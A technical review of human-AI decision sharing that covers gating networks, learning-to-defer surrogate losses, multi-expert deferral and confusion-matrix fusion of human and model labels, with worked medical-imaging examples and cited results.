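# Gating networks that choose between AI-only, human-only and joint decisions

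## Three ways to share a decision between a person and a model

A gating network, or gate, is a small model that chooses who decides each case. When a person and an AI can both do the job, the gate can leave the case to the AI, pass it to the person, or draw on both. Most of the research concerns classification, which means sorting cases into fixed categories, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a statement is true. A person and a model that are similarly accurate often make mistakes on different cases, so a system that picks the right one for each case can be more accurate than either alone.

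A pathologist who examines a small patch of colon tissue under a microscope may call it normal, serrated (a growth with a saw-toothed outline), adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer) or adenocarcinoma (cancer). A collection from Chaoyang Hospital holds 6,160 images of such patches, of which 1,816 are normal, 1,163 serrated, 937 adenoma and 2,244 adenocarcinoma (*Unifying Multiple Foundation Models for Advanced Computational Pathology*, 2025). In *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that got about 82% of the collection's test patches right, while the pathologists scored between 86% and 99%. The classifier could still be useful, because hospitals have a limited number of pathologists and because it is right on some patches that a given pathologist gets wrong.

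### Modes, gate and combiner

In AI-only mode, the classifier's label is final and nobody looks at the patch. In human-only mode, the system passes the patch to a pathologist, whose label is final. Researchers call this "deferral", and they call training models to do it "learning to defer". In joint mode, the final label depends on both the classifier and the pathologist.

A classifier's raw output for a patch is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. Suppose it gives serrated 0.46, adenoma 0.44, normal 0.08 and adenocarcinoma 0.02. The label is then "serrated", because that probability is the largest, though adenoma is only 0.02 lower. The probabilities can be trusted only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 46% of the patches given 0.46 for serrated really are serrated. Raw scores often need correcting first. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring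 and Wolitzky (2025) used a language model to check facts. They sorted its scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

The gate's output has the same form, but its probabilities concern the modes and not the tissue directly. In *DeCoDe*, He, Zou and colleagues (2025) built about the simplest version, for a single person. Their gate outputs one number for each of the three modes, and the mode with the largest number is chosen. With more people, the gate needs more outputs. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give their gate one output for the AI alone, one for each expert alone, and one for the AI together with each expert. One of their examples is a galaxy image with two simulated experts, which researchers make by adding errors to correct labels. The gate put 0.59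 on the AI with expert 2 and 0.40 on the AI alone. The AI's own label was wrong, but expert 2's label and the merged answer were right.

A module called the combiner merges the AI's probabilities and the person's label into one answer. In the tissue system, it is a small two-layer neural network. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides alone, so at 0% coverage a person takes part in every case.

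The gate normally chooses before any person has answered. In both the tissue system and the galaxy system, its only input is the image. In DeCoDe, its input is a list of visual features that another network has predicted from the image. Choosing first saves money because the hospital pays for a pathologist's label only when the gate requests one. However, the gate cannot check whether the person and the model agree, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about how each performs on similar images.

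Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a procedure that runs in the opposite order and has no gate. A person and an AI answer every case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person breaks the tie. In the paper's datasets, this required 28 to 44% fewer human answers than a majority vote among three people. But it always needs at least one human answer per case, while a gate can leave some cases to the AI alone.

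### Fusion and assisted decisions

Joint mode covers two quite different procedures. In fusion, the person answers without seeing any of the AI's output, and a formula or model merges the two answers. In an assisted decision, the person sees some of the AI's output (a label, a probability, perhaps an explanation) and then makes the final call. The three gates above all use fusion, while most experiments on people working with AI study assisted decisions. A result about one doesn't settle the other, but the two are easy to confuse because papers use different terms for them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, call the assisted decision "augmentation" and reserve "collaboration" for a sustained back-and-forth between person and machine. The tissue system's "collaboration module" merges the two answers without showing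 the pathologist any of the AI's output. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "human-on-the-loop" for a person who reviews the AI's output and may change it, which is again an assisted decision.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared assisted decisions with the confirmation tree, which keeps the human and AI answers independent. The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points over the pooled data.

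Conflicts between the person's own answer and the AI's explain most of this result. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker was right only 47% of the time. Since the AI was right on 77% of all cases, ignoring good advice lowered people's accuracy more than resisting bad advice raised it.

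This is strong evidence that showing people the AI's answer wastes some of its value, but weaker evidence for the kind of fusion that gates use. The tree used a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and part of its lead comes from that extra opinion. A combiner usually has only one person's label. The tree also depends on people who can do the task unaided. In spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without help were right 51% of the time, it did worse than some versions of AI advice that came with explanations.

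Agarwal and colleagues leave fusion out of the designs they consider because people may exaggerate their answers if they know a formula will dilute them, and a designer would have to allow for that.

### A hundred patches

Suppose a classifier and a pathologist each label the same 100 patches, with these invented results.

| | Pathologist right | Pathologist wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
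| AI wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The AI scores 80 and the pathologist 75. A perfect selector, which always picks the right answer when at least one of the two is right, scores 62 + 18 + 13 = 93. No method that only chooses between the two answers can beat that, because both are wrong on the remaining 7 patches.

A real gate does worse. Suppose it sends 20 of the 100 patches to the pathologist, who gets 14 right. The AI would have got 9 of those 20 right. Working alone, the AI would be right on 80 of the 100 patches, so it is right on 80 − 9 = 71 of the patches it keeps. The system as a whole gets 71 + 14 = 85 right.

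The general rule takes two lines. Let *s* be the share of cases that the gate sends to the person, *H* the person's accuracy on those cases and *A* the AI's accuracy on the same cases. Let *K* be the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Then

$$\text{system accuracy} = (1-s)K + sH$$

$$\text{AI accuracy} = (1-s)K + sA$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the cases the AI keeps, which are the same either way:

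$$\text{system accuracy} = \text{AI accuracy} + s\,(H - A)$$

With the numbers above, 0.80 + 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.85.

This identity depends on the gap between the pathologist and the AI on the cases sent, not on the pathologist's overall score of 75. A person who is worse than the AI on average can therefore still raise the system's accuracy, but the gate needs information about both of them. Sending 20 patches at random would lower the system's accuracy to 79 on average, while sending exactly the 13 patches that only the pathologist gets right would raise it to the ceiling of 93, at 87% coverage. A common rule sends a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is low. This rule uses information only about the AI, so it finds patches where *A* is low, but some of them will be among the 7 that the pathologist also gets wrong.

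The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues applies the same calculation to real people. Its AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and about 1,500 participants judged statements true or false in the first stage. From their answers, the study predicted an accuracy of 67.3% for people without AI help, 73.3% for the AI alone, and 74.8% for a gate that automated the confident cases and left the rest to unaided people. Although people were six points less accurate than the AI overall, deferring to them raised predicted accuracy by a point and a half because they did better than the AI where it was unsure. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases raised the prediction only to 75.1%, so assistance added almost nothing to plain deferral. When the researchers ran these policies with new participants, every result fell within 1.6 points of its prediction.

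Their calculation also shows a risk in using the identity, which is that the person's accuracy on the cases sent can change with the gate. People who receive only the AI's doubtful cases adjust what they expect to see, so a designer may misestimate *H* by measuring it on people who work through the full stream of cases.

Fusion can raise the score above 85. Of the 20 patches the gate sent, the pathologist got 6 wrong. Suppose one of them is the patch from earlier, which the classifier put at serrated 0.46 and adenoma 0.44. The pathologist calls it adenocarcinoma, but it is an adenoma. If the gate chooses joint mode for this patch, the combiner receives both the AI's probabilities and the pathologist's label. The combiner may have learned from its training data that when this pathologist wrongly says "adenocarcinoma", the truth is usually adenoma and rarely serrated. Together with the AI's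 0.44 for adenoma, this pattern can be enough to make adenoma the merged answer. The system then scores 86, with no extra work for the pathologist.

Neither party had named the right class for that patch, so the perfect selector would have missed it. The maximum score from choosing between the two answers is 93, which fusion can in principle exceed when there are three or more classes. With only two classes, the parties give the same answer whenever both are wrong, and a combiner that never changes an answer both parties agree on cannot correct it.

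The same table also covers assisted decisions. In their study of advice, Berger and colleagues assume that people do not change an answer the AI agrees with. Accuracy then depends on how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. If they did both perfectly, they would score 62 + 13 + 18 = 93, which is also the selector's ceiling. In the pooled results from the ten datasets, people accepted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates, they would score 62 + 0.80 × 13 + 0.34 × 18, or about 78.5, which is better than the pathologist alone and worse than the AI alone. The rates come from other tasks and would differ here, but they show how a person with good advice can still be less accurate than the AI giving it.

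### The price of a human answer

Many gates would hardly ever choose the AI if only accuracy mattered. In their paper on coverage, Zhang and colleagues expect this of their own gate when it has no minimum coverage to meet, because experts usually outperform the model. But Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* that radiology departments already produce far more images than the available staff can read. They add that most methods for combining human and AI answers ignore the time and effort required of the human.

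Designers therefore add a penalty for human work during training. The tissue system of Zhang and colleagues adds one unit for every label a person supplies. The system of He and colleagues applies the same penalty to joint mode as to deferral, which makes sense for fusion because the person does the same work either way. A flat penalty is still a simplification, because some cases take people longer than others. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put it at 50-50. A gate that keeps the confident cases for the AI leaves people with the slow ones, so cutting the number of cases they handle by 80% may save somewhat less than 80% of their hours.

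In the worked example, the gate uses 20 readings to gain 5 correct labels, or four readings for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed cancer does and what else the pathologist could be doing. Once someone has decided how many readings a correct label is worth, the gate has to estimate, for each patch and before anyone has looked at it, how much more likely a correct label is if the pathologist takes part, alone or together with the AI. It then decides whether that gain justifies the pathologist's time.

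## From rejecting hard cases to deferring to a person, 1970 to 2023

The simplest way to pick out the cases that need a person uses only the classifier's own probabilities. Under the standard rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, a classifier rejects a case, giving no answer, when its largest class probability is below a threshold *t*. Hellman and Raviv (1970) explain in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the best threshold depends on the relative losses from errors and rejections. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. If the largest probability is *p*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so rejecting is better when *p* is below 1 − *c*. If the loss from a rejection is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.9.

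Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how many cases the rule can reject. Each rejected case had more than a 1 − *t* chance of being misclassified, so the share of rejected cases is at most the classifier's overall error rate divided by 1 − *t*. A classifier that gets 5% of cases wrong will reject at most half of all cases at a threshold of 0.9.

Later gates use Chow's idea of assigning a penalty to handing over a case. But the decisions made by Chow's rule are only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, and it applies the same penalty to every rejection, as if whoever receives the rejected cases were equally good at all of them.

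The gating network comes from research on training several neural networks together. When one network learns several subtasks, training on one of them tends to disturb what it has learned about the others. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, split the work among several small networks, which they called experts, and added a gating network to choose between them. The gate computes a score $x_j$ for each expert and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

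$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to 1.

The training objective mattered as much as the gate. Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs in proportion to the gate's probabilities and measured the error of the blend. Suppose the right output is 1, two experts output 0 and 2, and the gate gives each a probability of 0.5. The blend is exactly 1, so its error is zero, although both experts are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the gate's probabilities as the chances of picking each expert, and averaged the experts' separate squared errors. In the example, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so both experts still have something to learn. Training then raises the gate's probability for an expert whose error on a case is below the weighted average, and lowers it for an expert whose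 error is above. (Their experiments used a logarithmic version of this objective, which trains the best-fitting expert fastest.)

They tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and different experts came to specialise in different pairs. The mixtures got 90% of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found on another vowel task that how the experts divided the cases depended strongly on the information the gate received.

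### Replacing one expert with a person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put a person in the place of one of the experts and introduced the name "learning to defer". Training can change the classifier and the gate, but it has to take the person as given. For each training case *i*, let $y_i$ be the true class, $\hat y_i$ the model's answer and $m_i$ the person's answer. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the gate defers the case and 0 if the model keeps it. With $\ell$ as the penalty for a wrong answer, the loss of the whole system is

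$$L=\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat y_i)+s_i\,\ell(y_i,m_i)\big]$$

Each case adds to the loss only the penalty of whoever answers it. If the person's penalty were the same on every case, minimising this loss would be the same as learning to reject with a fixed penalty per rejection. Madras and colleagues use the example of melanoma that lacks pigment to explain why a constant penalty is unrealistic. A model may be bad at detecting it, but a doctor may be even worse, in which case the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

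An invented example with 100 skin lesions shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model's top probability matches its accuracy in each row.

| Kind of lesion | Cases | Model right | Doctor right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, pigmented | 60 | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| Without pigment | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| Doctor knows the patient's history | 20 | 15 (75%) | 19 (95%) |

The model alone gets 84 right and the doctor alone 83. A confidence threshold of 0.7 defers the unpigmented lesions to the doctor, which lowers the total to 82. A threshold of 0.8 also defers the lesions with a known history, which raises the total to 86. Deferring only the lesions with a known history would give 57 + 12 + 19 = 88, but no threshold can do this. The model is less confident about the unpigmented lesions, so any threshold high enough to defer the lesions with a known history also defers the unpigmented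 ones.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that reaches 88. Write $\eta_y(x)$ for the probability that a case with input *x* belongs to class *y*, *Y* for the true class and *M* for the person's answer. The gate should defer when

$$P(M=Y\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y \eta_y(x)$$

If the model answers with its most probable class, it is wrong with probability $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$. If the person answers, they are wrong with probability $1-P(M=Y\mid x)$. The rule picks the smaller of the two for every *x*, so no other two-way gate with the same input can make fewer errors on average. If a human answer costs *c*, the left side becomes $P(M=Y\mid x)-c$. Chow's rule is then the special case in which the person is always right.

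### Training the classifier and the gate together

The rule suggests training a classifier, training a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and comparing the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag call this the confidence method. Because this method trains the classifier without taking the person into account, a small classifier may use up its capacity on cases that the person will take anyway. They simulated data with two groups of cases and an expert who was as accurate as possible on one of them, and restricted the classifier and the gate to straight boundaries. Training the classifier and the gate together gave 6.4 points more accuracy than the confidence method.

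Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how large this disadvantage can get with two classes. They measure a model family's flexibility by its VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For any family of classifiers, some combination of data and expert makes training in stages worse than joint training by at least 1/(*d* + 1), or about 3 percentage points when *d* = 30. The gap can shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the gate, so a large network may lose little if it is trained without taking the person into account. Training in stages also helps when human answers are scarce, because the classifier can learn from every case with a known class, including those the person never saw.

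Joint training needs a loss that a network can minimise. The number of errors won't do, because a small change in a network's weights usually changes no answers, so the count gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating deferral as one more class. For the four tissue types in the colon example, the network has five outputs, four for the tissues and one for "defer", written ⊥. A softmax turns all five into probabilities *q*, and the loss on one case is

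$$L_{CE}=-\log q_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards probability on the true class. The second rewards probability on "defer", but only when the person was right.

Averaged over many cases with the same *x*, the true classes carry weights $\eta_y(x)$, which add up to 1, and "defer" carries the weight $P(M=Y\mid x)$. A sum of this kind is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

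$$q_y=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+P(M=Y\mid x)},\qquad q_\perp=\frac{P(M=Y\mid x)}{1+P(M=Y\mid x)}$$

If the pathologist is right on 70% of patches like the one with probabilities of 0.46, 0.44, 0.08 and 0.02, dividing those four probabilities and the pathologist's 0.70 by their sum, 1.7, gives about 0.27, 0.26, 0.05 and 0.01 for the tissues and 0.41 for "defer". The largest output is "defer", as the optimal rule requires. The largest output always agrees with the rule because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change their order.

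A surrogate with this property is consistent, which means that, out of all possible functions, the one that minimises the surrogate also minimises the number of errors. Without consistency, better training can make decisions worse. The loss that Madras and colleagues had adapted from mixtures of experts isn't consistent. Mozannar and Sontag trained a version of it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The classifier's loss on the training images went to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the system learned never to defer.

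Their consistent loss beat the confidence method by about one point on this task. The gap was much larger when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, their loss scored 70.1% and the confidence method 62.3%. In another test, the expert's answers came from crowdworkers' labels for the same kind of photographs and were right 95.2% of the time. The system trained with their loss reached 96.3% while the classifier handled about half the images alone, and the confidence method reached 95.1%.

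A system can become more accurate and still treat groups less fairly. Mozannar and Sontag also used tweets that annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. They measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged when they were in African-American English than when they were not. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for the system that combined them by the confidence method. Training with their own loss function did not significantly reduce the gap.

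### Where consistency was not enough

Consistency describes the best of all possible functions, so it guarantees nothing about a particular network with limited capacity and data. Several problems appeared in such networks.

One problem is that the estimated probabilities can exceed 1. Solving the formula for $q_\perp$ gives the person's estimated chance of being right as $q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$, so if an imperfectly trained network outputs 0.6 for "defer", the estimate is 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick proposed a one-vs-all loss in 2022 that avoids this. It trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and another for whether the person will be right, so every estimate stays between 0 and 1. This loss is also consistent. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) criticize it in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* for treating the classes as unrelated, although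 exactly one is correct.

Another problem is underfitting, in which the classifier learns its own task less well than it could. When the person is right, the cross-entropy surrogate rewards both the true class and "defer", which must share a total probability of 1. If the person is always right, the ideal output for the true class is only 0.5, even when that class is certain. Montreuil and colleagues credit Narasimhan and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2022 and proposing a correction that can be applied after training.

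In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) found a more basic failure. On data where some linear classifier and linear gate together make no errors, the existing methods they tested failed to find a pair close to that one. The cross-entropy surrogate, for example, penalises the classifier's errors even on cases the gate defers to a person who is right. A linear classifier can't fit every case, so trying to fit the deferred ones makes it fit the ones it should keep less well.

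They also proved that the task itself is hard. A computer can efficiently find a straight boundary that separates two classes perfectly, if one exists. Once deferral is added, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even slightly fewer errors than coin-flipping unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that seem to have none. The proof uses a person who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only if the gate sends the case to the classifier and the classifier answers "yes", so the "yes" region is the overlap of two half-spaces. Finding such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard.

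Mozannar and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is an exact method that minimises the number of training errors with a mixed-integer linear programme, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case, the yes-or-no variable $r_i$ records whether the gate defers it, and $t_i$ records whether the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier's mistake counts only if the gate keeps the case. Expressing this would normally require multiplying the two variables, but max(0, $t_i-r_i$) gives the same value and keeps the problem linear. A designer can add constraints that limit deferrals or require equal error rates between groups. The method becomes slow on large datasets.

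The second is a new surrogate that works with ordinary neural networks:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(q_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,q_\perp\big)$$

When the person is right, the new loss counts probability on the true class and probability on "defer" equally. Suppose the network puts 0.90 on "defer" and 0.05 on the true class. The cross-entropy surrogate is then 3.10, nearly all of it because the true class got a low probability, while the new loss is 0.10. The new loss is also realizable-consistent, meaning that minimising it finds a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, if such a pair exists within a suitable model family, such as linear models.

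On 1,000 simulated cases with some noise, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real human answers to tasks that included photographs, tweets and chest X-rays, the surrogate was only competitive with the best earlier method, so the failure may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. The surrogate may also leave the classifier poor on the cases it usually defers, which is a problem if the person is ever unavailable. To limit this, the researchers add a term that trains the classifier on every case, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

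Earlier work left open whether one loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that a family of losses published in 2024 has both properties.

### Deferring to several experts

With several experts, the gate must decide whether to ask one and which one to ask. The optimal rule is nearly the same as with a single expert. It compares the model's highest class probability with each expert's chance of being right on *x* and picks the largest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, allow each expert a separate cost, such as a penalty for errors plus a fixed fee, and extend the cross-entropy surrogate to this setting. They also prove a stronger guarantee than consistency, which limits how far the decisions can be from the best in a given model family when training stops a little short of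 the optimum. For the cross-entropy version, this limit grows in proportion to the number of experts plus one.

The underfitting also grows, because the extended loss adds a term for every expert who is right. The ideal outputs are now divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. If the model is certain of a class and four experts each have a 90% chance of being right, the divisor is 4.6, and the difference between 1 and 0.9 shrinks to about 0.02. The order is still correct, but a small training error can reverse it. Montreuil and colleagues also show that a case which all four experts get right affects the network's scores five times as much as it would without them, so training gives the most weight to cases where the choice of expert matters least.

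Some repairs create new problems. The PiCCE loss rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score. Montreuil and colleagues show that it lowers the scores of all the other experts who were also right, so the gate can stop choosing a specialist who is useful on a few rare cases. In 2025, Mao and colleagues extended realizable consistency to several experts, including systems where the classifier is fixed and only the gate is trained. But the version with the strongest guarantees rewards the total probability on all the correct options, and Montreuil and colleagues object that this doesn't train the network to rank them.

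Their solution, from 2026, separates the two estimates again. A softmax output predicts the class, and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert predicts whether that expert will be right. In tests on a dataset of clothing images, it beat the cross-entropy surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. The design resembles the confidence method of 2019 and 2020, except that the outputs may share most of one network and be trained at the same time. The classifier again learns to handle every case, including those an expert will take, so the old objection about small classifiers still applies. The bounds from Charusaie and colleagues suggest that separate estimates are a reasonable choice for large networks, and that joint training is more valuable when the classifier has to be simple.

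The gate may also choose what information an expert sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks both an expert and a source of information, such as a set of retrieved passages, before seeing the source's contents. The optimal rule finds the best source for each expert, counting its fee and including the option of no advice, and then compares the experts, each paired with its best option. If a source contains the AI's answer, the result is an assisted decision. The theory treats each expert as a fixed function of the case and the advice, but people may change how they respond to advice over time.

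Training on the product of two losses, one for choosing the expert and one for choosing the source of advice, can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without advice. With exponential losses, however, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system picks the expert with the lower score, so it rejects expert 1 because of the high cost with advice, an option it would never use.

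The proposed alternative uses one expert's unaided answers, which every training record contains, as a reference. Suppose this reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, and another expert, given a certain source, is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of those the reference expert gets wrong. The other expert's error rate with that source is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and one other task, this method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested when all the sources were revealed in training.

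### What a two-way choice gives up

All these losses train a rule that picks either the model or the human to answer each case, and even the best such rule sometimes wastes evidence. Suppose that half the patients with a certain kind of chest X-ray have pneumonia and half have fluid in the lungs. The model can use the X-ray to rule out a collapsed lung but can't tell pneumonia from fluid, so it is right half the time. A doctor who goes by the patients' histories always recognises fluid but has to guess between pneumonia and a collapsed lung, so the doctor is right on all the fluid cases and half the pneumonia cases, or 75% overall. The best two-way rule defers all these patients to the doctor and also gets 75%. A combiner could use the X-ray to change each of the doctor's "collapsed lung" answers to "pneumonia" and get 100%.

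The general comparison is

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_y P(Y=y\mid x,m)\Big]\ \ge\ \max\Big\{\max_y\eta_y(x),\;P(M=Y\mid x)\Big\}$$

The left side is the accuracy of an ideal combiner, which picks the most probable class given both the input and the person's answer *m*. The right side is the accuracy of the optimal two-way rule. The left side can't be smaller, because a combiner could give the model's answer or repeat the person's for any input.

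Real combiners have to learn $P(Y=y\mid x,m)$ from data, which is harder than learning when to defer. Mozannar and Sontag point out that their loss uses only whether the expert was right, not which label the expert gave. In the X-ray example, that would be enough to learn that the doctor misses half the pneumonia cases, but a combiner also needs to learn that the doctor labels the missed cases as collapsed lungs.

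## Combining human and model judgements, 2020 to 2022

A combiner has to estimate how likely each class is, given the model's output and the person's answer. It can't do this by counting matching past cases, because the model's output is a list of decimals that almost never repeats exactly. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) splits the estimate into two parts that are easier to measure.

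### Multiplying the two judgements

One part is the model's calibrated probability for each class, $p_y$. The other describes how the person tends to err. A confusion matrix is a table with a column for each true class and a row for each possible answer. Its entry $\varphi_{my}$ is the chance that the person answers *m* when the true class is *y*, so a person who never erred would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the person answers *m*, the fused probability of class *y* is

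$$P(Y=y\mid m,p)=\frac{\varphi_{my}\,p_y}{\sum_k \varphi_{mk}\,p_k}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the model's probability as the starting estimate and the person's answer as new evidence.

Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a person who is right 80% of the time on either class picks the second. For the first class, the product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, because this person wrongly picks the second class 20% of the time. For the second class, it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The fused probability of the second class is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The first class would have had the higher fused probability only if the model had given it more than 0.8.

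With more classes, it also matters which mistakes the person makes. In the earlier example, the classifier gave a tissue patch 0.46 for serrated and 0.44 for adenoma, while the pathologist called it adenocarcinoma. The third column below gives invented entries from this pathologist's confusion matrix.

| True class | Classifier's probability | Chance that the pathologist says "adenocarcinoma" | Product | Fused probability |
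|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| Serrated | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.0092 | 0.10 |
| Adenoma | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.0660 | 0.70 |
| Adenocarcinoma | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 0.19 |

Adenoma wins because this pathologist hardly ever mistakes serrated tissue for cancer and the classifier considers cancer unlikely.

The rule gives an overconfident model too much weight. Suppose a model gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 but is right only 75% of the time at that level, and the same person picks the second class. The first class wins with the raw probabilities, by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, but loses with the correct ones, by 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Kerrigan and colleagues correct for this with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9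 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

Temperature scaling does not change which class a model ranks first, so it does not affect the model's own accuracy. The researchers could therefore use it to compare classifiers that gave identical labels with different degrees of confidence. Fusion made about as many errors as the classifier alone when the classifier was very overconfident, and about as many as the person alone when it was very underconfident. It made fewer errors with a calibrated classifier than at either extreme.

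The temperature is a single number, but a confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 entries. Kerrigan and colleagues initially assume that the person is about as accurate as the classifier was in training and spreads any errors evenly, then update this estimate with the person's actual answers. As few as ten labelled images gave useful estimates. Ten images are too few to estimate 100 entries well, so most of the early gain must come from weighing the model's confidence against the person's general reliability. A version for datasets without correct labels estimates the true classes along with the other parameters, but it needs more human answers.

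They tested the rule on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on noisy photographs in 16 classes from ImageNet, a larger collection. The table gives error rates in per cent after fitting on about 5,000 images.

| Photographs and classifier | Person | Classifier | Fusion of the two labels | Fusion with calibrated probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.62 | 11.28 | 4.70 | 3.83 |
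| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 4.62 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet, least noise, VGG-19 | 9.99 | 11.10 | 6.78 | 6.03 |
| ImageNet, most noise, VGG-19 | 39.76 | 22.07 | 21.89 | 19.63 |

In the first row, adding a classifier with more than twice the person's error rate still removed about a sixth of the person's errors. Combining only the two labels didn't help there, because a label alone doesn't show when the classifier is unsure. The researchers drew one answer per image at random from those of several crowdworkers, so the "person" in these tests is a composite.

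### When both parties read the same cue

The rule assumes that the two judgements are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is known, the model's output does not help predict the person's answer. This assumption fails when the same feature misleads both the model and the person.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans contain a tumour. A shadow appears on 80 of these and on 180 of the 900 healthy scans. The person answers "tumour" whenever the shadow is there, and so is right on 80% of the tumour scans and 80% of the healthy ones. The model also relies only on the shadow. It is well calibrated, so it gives scans with the shadow a tumour probability of 80/260, or 0.31. When the person answers "tumour", the rule multiplies 0.31 by 0.8 for "tumour" and 0.69 by 0.2 for "healthy", then normalises the results to get a fused tumour probability of 0.64.

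The true chance is still 0.31 because the person's answer added no information, but the rule has counted the shadow twice. As a result, fusion now calls all 260 of these scans tumours and gets 800 of the 1,000 right. The model alone would have called every scan healthy and got 900 right, though it would have missed every tumour. Later work uses the term "information overlap" for the share of the AI's information that the person already has, which is all of it here.

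Kerrigan and colleagues measured how far their data departed from the assumption that the model's and the person's labels are independent once the true class is known. Under independence, the model's label would give zero extra information about the person's label. It gave 0.03 to 0.04 bits for CIFAR-10 and 0.12 to 0.36 bits for the ImageNet photographs. The dependence was strongest on the noisiest images, so their combination rule is least reliable on hard cases.

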